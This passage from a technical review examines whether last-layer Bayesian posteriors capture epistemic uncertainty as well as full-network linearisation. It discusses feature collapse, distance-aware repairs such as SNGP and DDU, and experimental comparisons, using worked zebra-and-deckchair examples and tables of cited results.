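$$\phi(x)^\top\left(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2} + (B^\top B)^{-1}\right)^{-1}\phi(x),$$

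where the matrix $B$, estimated from the training data, makes an allowance for uncertainty in the earlier layers. The allowance can raise the zebras' variance, but the deckchair's rises by the same amount. Full-network linearisation can separate the two, because it also uses gradients with respect to the earlier weights, and those can differ between inputs with identical features.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3 by arithmetic, so the argument depends on steps 2 and 3. These are claims about what training does, and they can be partly true. For example, if the deckchair maps to $(1, 0.1)$ instead, its variance is 0.015. This is still small, but it is 50% higher than a zebra's, which is enough to rank the deckchair above every zebra.

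### What training discards

Training does little to preserve distinctions that don't help a network fit its training data. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) examine the usual ways of training a neural-linear model in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*. A feature that varies only where there are no data cannot improve the fit, and weight decay penalises the weights it needs. Without weight decay, training neither discourages nor encourages such features, and few training runs in their experiments produced them.

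Training on the marginal likelihood can be worse, because it actively rewards merging. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on a network's features and trains the two together. A last-layer posterior trained this way is the special case with a linear kernel. Late in training the part of the objective that measures fit approaches a constant, which leaves the penalty

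$$\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert,$$

where $K$ holds the similarity between every pair of training inputs. With unit noise, two training inputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ cost $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the network moves both to $(1,0)$, the cost falls to $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The objective therefore favours the merged features whenever the network can still fit the labels. In a two-dimensional illustration, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes.

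The larger test used CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar ones. One deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, on the features of an unconstrained network, and 0.959 on features constrained to preserve distances. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. These figures overstate the effect of the constraint, because the unconstrained network was a VGG-19 and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet, a newer design whose layers add corrections to their input instead of replacing it. A Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no constraint scored 0.932. Most of the gap in the first comparison may therefore come from the older architecture or the way it was combined with a Gaussian process.

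In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) fitted a probability density to the features of handwritten digits, then computed it for the features of clothing pictures. The density values for digits and clothing overlapped in a VGG-16 and in LeNet, a small early image network, but separated much better in a constrained ResNet-18.

Their hardest test paired ImageNet with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, picked because they fool an ordinary classifier. The scores are AUROCs:

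| Network | Softmax entropy | Density of the features | Disagreement among three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

In the two residual networks, the features held some information about unfamiliarity that the softmax output did not show. In VGG-16, the density was little better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images, while three separately trained copies disagreed somewhat more on those images. No score in the table is high enough to rely on. A low density score doesn't prove that the features collapsed, since a simple density can miss a difference in the features.

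### Gaps between the data

Even an input that lies between two groups of training examples can be unfamiliar. The network interpolates smoothly there, and a last-layer posterior tends to assign low uncertainty to the interpolated predictions.

Thakur and colleagues removed a range of one variable's values from the training data of small regression problems, then measured how much higher a model's epistemic uncertainty was inside the gap than outside it. The table shows those changes alongside the change in the neural-linear model's error, computed from their results. SNGP and LUNA are two of the repairs described below.

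| Data and variable with the gap | Neural-linear: error | Neural-linear: uncertainty | SNGP: uncertainty | Deep ensemble: uncertainty | LUNA: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts, speed | +11% | +24% | +38% | +27% | +59% |
| Concrete, cement | +32% | −6% | −6% | +121% | +56% |
| Concrete, superplasticiser | +84% | +5% | −3% | +163% | +416% |
| Boston housing, rooms | +6% | −7% | −11% | −6% | −11% |
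| Boston housing, poorer residents | +7% | −6% | −6% | +19% | +29% |
| Boston housing, pupils per teacher | −1% | −4% | −7% | +40% | +61% |

Missing uncertainty does little harm in the Boston rows, because the predictions in the gap were about as good as elsewhere. The harmful failures are in the concrete rows. For superplasticiser, the error nearly doubled but the neural-linear model's uncertainty barely changed, while the ensemble's uncertainty more than doubled.

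Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, found the same weakness in last-layer posteriors with features trained on the marginal likelihood. Uncertainty was adequate far from the data and too small between data points. They tested it on four datasets with gaps, two of them from robot arms (Sarcos and WAM). The figures are average log-likelihoods for networks with leaky ReLU units, and higher is better:

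| Dataset | Network alone | Last-layer posterior | Last-layer posterior with derivative prior | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | −5,801 | −116 | −11.7 | −5.2 |
| CO2 | −15.7 | −11.2 | −2.0 | −6.7 |
| Sarcos | −199 | −380 | −52 | −7.6 |
| WAM | −39.5 | −379 | −35.4 | −4.8 |

On the two robot datasets, the posterior did worse than no posterior. A log-likelihood of −380 means the errors were about 27 times the predicted standard deviation, in root-mean-square terms. This problem did not appear on ordinary test data. On a power-plant dataset without a gap, the plain network, the last-layer posterior and the repaired version all scored −2.77.

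This is a problem for anyone who tunes a model on held-out data. Thakur and colleagues show two neural-linear models with nearly equal test likelihoods, but only one is uncertain in the gap. The other scored slightly higher, so a search over settings would have picked it.

A last-layer posterior can still capture the uncertainty in a gap between training points. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) fitted a one-dimensional regression with such a gap and made only the output layer random. Their network's predictions were far more uncertain in the gap than those of a network with random weights throughout, which had 200 times as many random weights. Both used the same crude approximation, a separate Gaussian for each weight. Whether a last-layer posterior shows more uncertainty in a gap depends on the features that training happens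 to produce.

### Repairs and their idea of distance

The best-known fix is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue that a model's uncertainty should grow with an input's distance from the training data. They pursue this in SNGP with one change to the features and one to the last layer.

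The change to the features aims at a two-sided condition. For some positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$, every pair of inputs should satisfy

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \le \lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert \le K_U\, d(x_1,x_2).$$

The left side rules out collapse, and the right side keeps the features from changing sharply when an input changes slightly. Residual networks can satisfy both bounds because each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most $c < 1$ times the distance between those inputs, the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Spectral normalisation keeps $c$ small by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector.

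The guarantee is weak. With $c = 0.5$, twelve blocks preserve at least 1/4,096 of the original distance, which rules out exact collapse but little else. In practice people allow more stretching. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit at 3 in their version of the method, the lowest value that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy. For $c$ above 1, this argument gives no lower bound. They also acknowledge that layers that reduce an image's resolution break the condition. The support for spectral normalisation therefore comes from experiments.

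SNGP also replaces the linear output layer with a Gaussian process, because a linear layer's variance depends on distance from zero rather than distance from the training data. In the zebra example, an input with features $(0.1, 0)$ has a variance of 0.0001, a hundredth of a zebra's, although no training input had such faint stripes. The Gaussian process uses a similarity measure that decreases with distance, so its variance returns to the prior's level away from the training features. Liu and colleagues show in a toy problem that both changes are needed. The model stays confident far from the training data if the output layer is linear, and where inputs have collapsed if the features are unconstrained.

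SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features, so it is still a last-layer posterior over transformed features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that, as a side effect of this approximation, SNGP was very uncertain in a region without data after training on a thousand examples, but almost as certain there as on the data after training on a million. Their alternative, DUE, summarises the training data with a small set of representative points and stays uncertain in such regions. It scored 0.958 on the house-number test, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that SNGP captures only part of the model's uncertainty, because it includes no uncertainty over the weights that compute the features. In the gap experiments above, SNGP's uncertainty fell inside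 the gap on five of the six datasets.

Mukhoti and colleagues drop the Gaussian process. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains a constrained network in the ordinary way and then fits one Gaussian per class to its features. An input counts as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians. On the house-number test, DDU scored 0.979, against 0.944 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and 0.977 for an ensemble of five. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 more closely, the ensemble scored slightly higher than DDU, at 0.921 against 0.913. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still placed DDU and DUE in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

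DDU also helps when some inputs are ambiguous. In an active-learning test, ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones by sixty to one in the unlabelled pool. Choosing digits to label by feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy never got past 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

Another option is to train the features for uncertainty. Thakur and colleagues' method, LUNA, attaches several output layers to the same features. Each is trained to fit the data, with a penalty when their slopes with respect to the input point in similar directions, so that they extrapolate differently where data are missing. LUNA then discards these outputs and fits an ordinary neural-linear model. The extra uncertainty did not always improve predictions. In the superplasticiser gap, LUNA's typical error was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the neural-linear model, and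 their log-likelihoods were almost equal. Watson and colleagues instead add a prior on the slope of the prediction near the training data, which preserves uncertainty about how fast the output changes there. This improved all four results in their table, but on the two robot datasets it still did far worse than the ensemble.

Each repair builds in a view of which inputs are far apart:

| Method | Assumption about distance |
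|---|---|
| SNGP, DUE | Inputs that are far apart as vectors differ in ways that matter |
| DDU | The same, and each class forms one compact cluster of features |
| LUNA | Different directions of change in the input should lead different models to different answers |
| Derivative prior | The output may change equally fast in every input direction, after rescaling |

These assumptions are reasonable for a concrete mix described by eight measurements, but doubtful for text. "Take two tablets with food" and "take ten tablets with food" differ by one word, and the difference could kill someone. "Have a couple of pills at mealtimes" shares almost no words with the first sentence but gives the same advice. Liu and colleagues accept this, and write that distance between sentences should describe similarity of meaning, not the number of edited tokens. Spectral normalisation can only preserve distances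 that already exist between the vectors entering the layers it constrains, so it cannot supply a distance based on meaning.

A language model's pretraining may supply part of it. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), tested whether the method could help BERT, an early language model, detect requests outside a dialogue system's scope. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP consistently beat other single-network methods on their image and language benchmarks. But out-of-scope requests usually concern a different topic, and differences of topic are among the easiest for pretrained features to capture, so success on this task is weak evidence about the tablets.

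### Features often keep more than the last layer uses

The main reply to the objection is that step 2 overstates what training throws away. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training the background usually matches the bird, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, first with mixed backgrounds and then with the background replaced by plain grey:

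| Training images with a matching background | Mixed backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land misclassified most images where the bird and background conflicted. It had still learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set in which background and bird were unrelated, made the model rely mainly on the bird. On standard benchmarks of this kind, this approach matched or beat the best existing methods.

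The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining. They trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the network classified images by the top half alone and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new linear layer on the same features could still classify the bottom half when it showed digits or clothes, but not reliably when it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than the digits above them.

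These experiments did not measure uncertainty, but the variance formula shows what they imply for it. Let one feature be the background and the other the bird. Take a hundred training images in which the two agree, with features $(1, s)$, where $s$ is how strongly the network represents the bird. An image in which they conflict has features $(1, -s)$. With unit noise and prior precision, the variances are:

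| Strength of the bird feature, $s$ | Variance when the cues agree | Variance when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the features keep both cues at full strength, a last-layer posterior is much more uncertain when the cues conflict than when they agree, even though they agreed in every training image. If one cue is kept at only a tenth of its strength, uncertainty is still five times higher when the cues conflict. The increase disappears only when the features lose that cue entirely. A last-layer posterior can therefore represent uncertainty about which cue to trust, provided that the network has kept both.

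That condition limits the reply. The bird's shape predicted the label in training, so the network had a reason to learn it. Whatever separates the deckchair from the zebras never helped predict any label, and Waterbirds gives no evidence that a network keeps such differences. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer on medical data can raise accuracy on the worst group, but that the method remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

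Broad pretraining probably helps, since predicting all kinds of text requires many more distinctions than classifying birds. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that training on very large unlabelled datasets might give well-behaved features without any constraint. That would make collapse rarer in large models but would not rule it out. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats collapse as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty in a single pass.

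### A ceiling in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a further restriction. Most of them rescale the activations just before the final linear layer. A common version divides the vector $h$ by the root mean square of its $r$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_j$:

$$\phi_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} h_k^2}.$$

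What follows is a derivation from the variance formula and not an experimental result. After the division the vector always has length $\sqrt r$, so the squared length of the features is at most $g_{\max}^2 r$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest gain in absolute value. Training data only ever reduce the variance of the weights, so in no direction does it exceed the prior's $1/\lambda$. Together these give

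$$v(x) \le \frac{g_{\max}^2\, r}{\lambda}.$$

Last-layer variance therefore has a ceiling, however strange the input. In the zebra example with unit gains, normalisation moves the training features to $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, with variances of 0.01 and 0.67. The second variance is now the highest possible, so no input can get more uncertainty than the leopard, which is in the training set. A real model has thousands of features and more room for unseen directions, but the same kind of limit applies.

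Normalisation also discards the length of $h$. Making the activations a thousand times larger leaves the features and the variance unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues on scaled-up inputs therefore does not carry over. Normalisation by itself keeps the logits finite, but they can still be large enough to give extreme confidence. With 4,096 features, unit gains and a weight vector of length 1, a logit can reach 64, which for a yes-or-no question means a probability within $10^{-27}$ of certainty.

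### Randomness before the last layer

Sharma and colleagues studied which networks with some random and some fixed weights can represent any predictive distribution. They proved that a wide enough network with $n$ outputs needs only $n$ random biases to approximate any continuous conditional distribution as closely as desired, as long as those biases come before the final layer.

The proof combines two known results. Any random outcome $Y$ given $x$ can be written as a fixed function $\tilde f(\eta, x)$ of the input and some independent noise $\eta$. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. So if a hidden layer carries both the noise and an intact copy of the input, later layers can learn $\tilde f$.

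A Gaussian distribution over last-layer weights cannot represent an output with two separate likely values. The output is $w^\top\phi(x)$, which is Gaussian at every input when $w$ is Gaussian, however good the features are. For example, if a quantity is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its most likely value never occurs. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a softmax can output any set of class probabilities without random weights.

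The theorem is about what a network could represent, including ordinary noise in the outcome. It does not guarantee that training will find a good distribution, or that the network will be more uncertain about the deckchair than about the zebras. It also does not imply that making every weight random is better. The proof needs an intact copy of the input, which a layer of limited width can destroy if all its weights are random.

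Sharma and colleagues' experiments on photographs suggest that the layers just before the last one matter most to a last-layer method. They fitted a separate Gaussian to each random weight in a Wide ResNet and trained the remaining weights as usual. The figures are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
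| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |

Making only the output layer random was no better than making nothing random. Including the last block, which computes the final features, cut the loss by 11% on both datasets compared with the output layer alone. Making every layer random gave the worst results. The comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline, so the gain from the last block may come only from correcting overall confidence.

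## Whether uncertainty over the whole network adds anything

Sharma and colleagues got their worst results when they made every layer random, but their approximation was crude, so a better posterior over all the weights might still outperform one over the last layer alone. The dispute at ICML 2026 is about full-network linearisation, a stronger candidate.

### Gradients as features

Full-network linearisation replaces the network $f$ with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights $\hat w$:

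$$f(x; w) \approx f(x;\hat w) + g(x)^\top(w-\hat w), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_w f(x;\hat w).$$

Each entry of $g(x)$ is the rate at which the output changes as one weight changes. The approximation is linear in the weights, so the variance formula for the last layer still applies, with $g(x)$ in place of $\phi(x)$. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is $\phi(x)$, so $g(x)$ contains the features plus one entry for every earlier weight.

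A Bayesian linear model uses its feature vectors only through their dot products, which measure how similar two inputs are. A function that returns such similarities is a kernel. The features alone give the conjugate kernel, and the full gradient gives the neural tangent kernel. The second is the first plus the similarity between the earlier-layer gradients. With either kernel $k$, the variance at a new input is

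$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[k(x,x) - k_x^\top\left(K+\lambda\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}k_x\right],$$

where $k_x$ holds the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, and $K$ holds the similarities among the training inputs.

In the zebra example, suppose the output's gradient with respect to one weight in an earlier layer is 2 for the striped deckchair and 0 for every training photograph. The deckchair's similarity to each zebra is still 1, but its similarity to itself rises from 1 to $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Its variance is $1 - 100/101 = 1/101$ using the last layer alone, but $5 - 100/101$, or about 4.01, using the full network.

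Two inputs with the same features can have different gradients because the gradient for an earlier weight depends on the value that comes into it. Suppose a weight connects one pixel to a hidden unit, and that pixel was 0 in every training photograph. The weight never affected the output during training, so weight decay shrank it to zero. In the photograph of the deckchair, the pixel is 2. The features stay the same because the weight is zero, but changing the weight would change the output.

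The extra gradients don't always help. If every zebra also had a gradient of 2 for that weight, the deckchair would have the same gradients as the zebras, and its variance under the full network would be 5/501, or about 0.01.

With the same prior precision and noise, the full network's variance is never lower than the last layer's, because treating more weights as unknown cannot make the output more certain. A larger variance is therefore not evidence that the full network's uncertainty estimates are better.

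### The argument from random matrices

Wilson and colleagues compare the two kernels in theory before they test them. Their yardstick is the marginal likelihood. They use its negative logarithm, the Bayes free energy, for which lower is better:

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2}(y-m)^\top(K+\lambda\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-m) + \frac12\log\lvert K+\lambda\sigma^2 I\rvert - \frac n2\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}.$$

Here $y$ is the vector of $n$ training targets, and $m$ is the vector of the model's average predictions for them under the prior. The first term measures misfit, and the second penalises kernels that allow many different functions.

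The theorem holds under strong assumptions. The network has random weights, a single output and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The number of training examples and the width of every layer grow towards infinity in a fixed ratio. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, and the targets are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so the inputs carry no information about the targets.

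With such targets, no model can have an average free energy per example below the entropy of a standard Gaussian, $(1+\ln 2\pi)/2$, or about 1.42. Both kernels reach this bound when the layers are much wider than the number of examples, as long as $\sigma^2$ is below 1 and the prior precision is right. For the last layer, the right precision is $1/(1-\sigma^2)$, which gives each output a prior variance of $1-\sigma^2$. The noise adds $\sigma^2$, bringing the total to 1, so the model correctly treats every target as unrelated noise of unit variance. This is a reasonable check on a kernel, but it doesn't test whether the deckchair gets more variance than a zebra.

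The theory favours the full network only when there are many more examples than features. With $r$ features, the last layer can account for at most $r$ independent patterns in the targets, and the model has to treat the rest as noise. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.001, each leftover pattern adds about 497 to the free energy, compared with the ideal 1.42. The full network has far more weights and can reach the ideal. Many practical cases fall under this exception. Wilson and colleagues give the example of ResNet50 on ImageNet, with about 626 training images per feature.

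They argue that the advantage is an artefact of random weights. When they trained networks and recomputed both free energies, the last layer's was lower than the full network's on synthetic data, images and small regression datasets.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. After training, $m$ is the network's own output, so $y-m$ is close to zero, the misfit term vanishes for both kernels, and only the penalty term remains. The full kernel is the last-layer kernel plus a term that can only add variance, so its penalty cannot be lower at equal $\lambda$, which most of these experiments used. Once the network fits its training data perfectly, a kernel of zero, meaning no epistemic uncertainty at all, would have a lower free energy than either. At that point, smaller variances at the training inputs lower the free energy, and variances at new inputs do not affect it.

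Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions prevent them from applying their theory directly to networks trained on realistic data. Their case against modelling uncertainty over the whole network therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

### Experiments with both posteriors

There was little direct evidence before 2026. Wilson and colleagues knew of only one earlier comparison of the two linearisations, and it used a one-dimensional toy problem. They also cite *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) as showing that a last-layer method performs comparably to a full Bayesian network.

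The abstract of that work makes the narrower claim that there was "limited value in adding multiple uncertainty layers". Brosse and colleagues first train a classifier and then estimate uncertainty in a separate stage. They tried four methods: two kinds of ensemble built from snapshots of a training run, an ensemble of logistic regressions fitted to resampled data, and repeated passes with randomly disabled units. They tested whether the estimates flag unfamiliar inputs and whether a model can improve its accuracy by declining to answer when it is least sure. These simple methods strongly outperformed an ordinary network on some hard benchmarks, including ImageNet. But a small gain from a few more random layers doesn't show how much a posterior over every layer would add. The 11% lower loss that Sharma and colleagues got from the last block is evidence in the opposite direction.

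To compare the posteriors on large networks, Wilson and colleagues draw samples instead of building the kernel matrix:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the trained weights.
2. Run gradient descent on the linearised network so that it fits the training data again. For classifiers, the targets are the original network's logits.
3. Keep the result as one sample and repeat, usually ten times.

Gradient descent removes the noise only in directions that affect the training outputs, and the remaining noise represents the uncertainty. The last-layer version adds noise only to the last layer's weights and leaves the other weights fixed.

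This procedure samples from a model without observation noise. When there are more examples than features, an exact fit would normally leave the last-layer weights no freedom to vary, so every variance would be zero. Some variance remains because trained features barely change in many directions, and gradient descent stops before it has corrected the noise there. Suppose each step halves the noise along the direction of the hundred zebras but removes only 0.5% along the direction of the one leopard. After ten steps, the zebra direction has about a millionth of its original variance and the leopard direction has 90%. After many more steps, both would be near zero. The last-layer variances in these experiments therefore depend partly on the step size and stopping time, which Wilson and colleagues set separately for each method.

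Across nine standard regression datasets, the last-layer approximation had a better negative log-likelihood than the full-network one on seven and a worse one on two. Only two of the gaps, on robot-arm data (Kin8nm) and song data, were larger than the reported spread for both methods, and both favoured the last layer. The test examples were random subsets of the same datasets, so these results don't cover unfamiliar inputs. Each method also had its own overall scale for uncertainty, fitted on held-out data, which removes most differences in the size of their uncertainty estimates.

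The image experiments do include unfamiliar inputs. The table gives AUROCs, using the variance of the top answer's probability as the uncertainty score:

| Network and training images | Own errors: full | Own errors: last layer | Unfamiliar: full | Unfamiliar: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits (MNIST) | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.928 |
| LeNet, clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.887 |
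| ResNet9, digits | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| ResNet9, clothes | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.965 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 |
| ResNet50, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither method is consistently better. That is fair for the table as a whole, but the results differ by task. The last layer matches or beats the full network at flagging errors in most rows, while the full network is usually better at flagging unfamiliar images, as expected from the argument about collapsed features. When the score is mutual information, the background section's measure of how much draws disagree, the full network is better on unfamiliar images in seven of the eight rows. The exception is ImageNet, where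 the full network scores 0.895 and the last layer scores 0.918.

Most of these leads are small, and the image scores come without any spread between runs. The lead is larger for the LeNet trained on clothes. Its last layer has an AUROC of 0.887, which means it puts 11.3% of pairs in the wrong order, about twice the full network's 5.4%.

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of posterior. On CIFAR-100, switching from variance to mutual information raised the full network's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.792 to 0.887, a larger difference than any between the two posteriors in the table.

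The last-layer approximation needs much less compute for the larger networks. For the ResNet50 on house numbers, it took 5 minutes instead of 92. On ImageNet, it took 10.7 hours instead of 22 and used 15 gigabytes of memory instead of 66.

The only language test used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Wilson and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then measured how well each posterior could be used to flag the model's errors. Over five runs, the full-network posterior had an AUROC of 0.842 ± 0.015, compared with 0.823 ± 0.025 for the last-layer posterior. The full-network posterior took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes, and the last-layer posterior took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes.

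They found no statistical difference, but five runs are too few to rule out a useful one. If the runs are independent, the gap of 0.019 is about one and a half standard errors, so the results fit a true gain of zero about as well as a true gain of 0.04. The experiment also used only one small model and one dataset with two possible answers, and it did not test unfamiliar inputs. It is therefore weak evidence about current language models, which are thousands of times larger and generate text.

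### A wider prior on the last layer

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues start from the opposite view, that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. They try to recover the full network's variance at the computational cost of the last layer:

1. For each training input, compute the gradients with respect to the earlier weights.
2. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts these gradients from the features, by least squares.
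3. For any input, use $A\phi(x)$ in place of its actual earlier-layer gradients.
4. Run Bayesian linear regression on the result.

However many earlier weights there are, step 4 needs only the $r \times r$ matrix $A^\top A + I$, which is the $B^\top B$ in the variance formula quoted in the section on fixed features. A random projection compresses the gradients, which avoids storing them in full. Estimating everything from 40% of the training data barely changed the regression results.

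The proof that the variance never falls is short. In the plain last-layer posterior, the prior covariance of the weights is $I$. The corrected method replaces it with $A^\top A + I$, which is at least as large in every direction. A wider prior with the same data gives a wider posterior. The proof uses no other property of $A$, so the theorem would also hold if $A$ were a matrix of random numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the extra uncertainty reflects anything about the earlier layers.

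The correction leaves the deckchair's variance at 1/101, although the full network would give 4.01. Every training photograph had an earlier-layer gradient of 0, so the best $A$ is zero and the prior does not change. No other $A$ could separate the deckchair from the zebras either, because their features are the same.

The correction can still change which features get the most variance. Suppose the leopard had an earlier-layer gradient of 2 and the zebras had 0. Then $A = (0, 2)$, and the prior variance along the leopard's feature rises from 1 to 5. Its posterior variance rises from 0.50 to 0.83, while the zebras' posterior variance stays at 1/101. If instead the zebras had the gradient of 2, the same fivefold increase in prior variance would raise their posterior variance by less than 1%, because a hundred examples leave the prior little influence. The correction mainly affects directions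 with little data, and it can increase the variance of some of them more than others, which a single prior precision cannot do.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues define a residual, the part of the actual gradients that the features cannot predict. They prove that the variance from their method is close to the full network's if the residual is small on both the training and the test inputs. As support, they show that a few directions account for most of the variation in their networks' gradients, but they acknowledge that the features may not capture those directions. In the deckchair example, the residual is zero on every training photograph and 2 on the deckchair, so checking the training data would not reveal the problem.

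The measured gains are substantial all the same. The table compares the plain last layer, the corrected one and the variational last layer, which trains its features and posterior together and makes no allowance for uncertainty in earlier weights:

| Test | Plain | Corrected | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, negative log-likelihood | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Concrete, negative log-likelihood | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
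| Energy, negative log-likelihood | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Power, negative log-likelihood | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Wine, negative log-likelihood | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| White wine against red, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Wheel bandit, δ = 0.5, regret | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Wheel bandit, δ = 0.9, regret | 5.30 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| Wheel bandit, δ = 0.99, regret | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

The wheel bandit tests exploration. Each situation is a random point in a disc, and the algorithm chooses among five actions. Inside radius δ, a safe action with a moderate reward is best. Outside it, one of the other four gives a much higher reward, depending on the quarter of the disc. At δ = 0.99, only 2% of situations fall outside, so an algorithm that becomes certain too early never finds the high rewards. Regret is measured as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. It was more than 50% for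 the plain last layer and about 20% for the corrected one.

A variational method with uncertainty in the last layer alone had almost the same regret on the bandit as the correction, so ignoring uncertainty in the earlier weights can't be why the plain last layer does so badly there. The variational method also matched the correction on two of the regression datasets and nearly matched it on the wine AUROC. These results make it hard to accept Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' interpretation of the bandit result as confirmation that uncertainty beyond the last layer improves exploration.

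The comparison is limited because the variational bandit scores come from separate experiments by Harrison and colleagues, and their method changes the features as well as the posterior. But the neural-linear scores they report are close to the plain last layer's, at 52.6 and 55.8 for δ = 0.99, so the two set-ups seem comparable.

On CIFAR-10, the correction reduced calibration error from 0.046 to 0.029. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.62 to 0.65, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. Both CIFAR-100 scores are low. Wilson and colleagues got 0.896 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a plain last layer on a ResNet50, so a better network improved detection far more than the correction did.

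None of these benchmark comparisons includes full-network linearisation, which Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show only in a one-dimensional illustration. Their results support one way of widening the last layer's prior, but don't show whether linearising the full network would do better still.

### Several approximations to the same posterior

A third paper from 2026, *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues), compares last-layer and whole-network posteriors while testing a different method. It shares five of its six authors with the paper by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, so it is not an independent check on their view. It reports results for several versions of the Laplace approximation but labels them inconsistently. They are all described as last-layer methods in the running text, but according to a table caption only those marked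 with an asterisk are. The caption is more likely to be right, because the scores in rows with and without the asterisk are very different. Wilson and colleagues also describe three of the methods without an asterisk (sampled Laplace, ELLA and VaLLA) as approximations to the full network's posterior.

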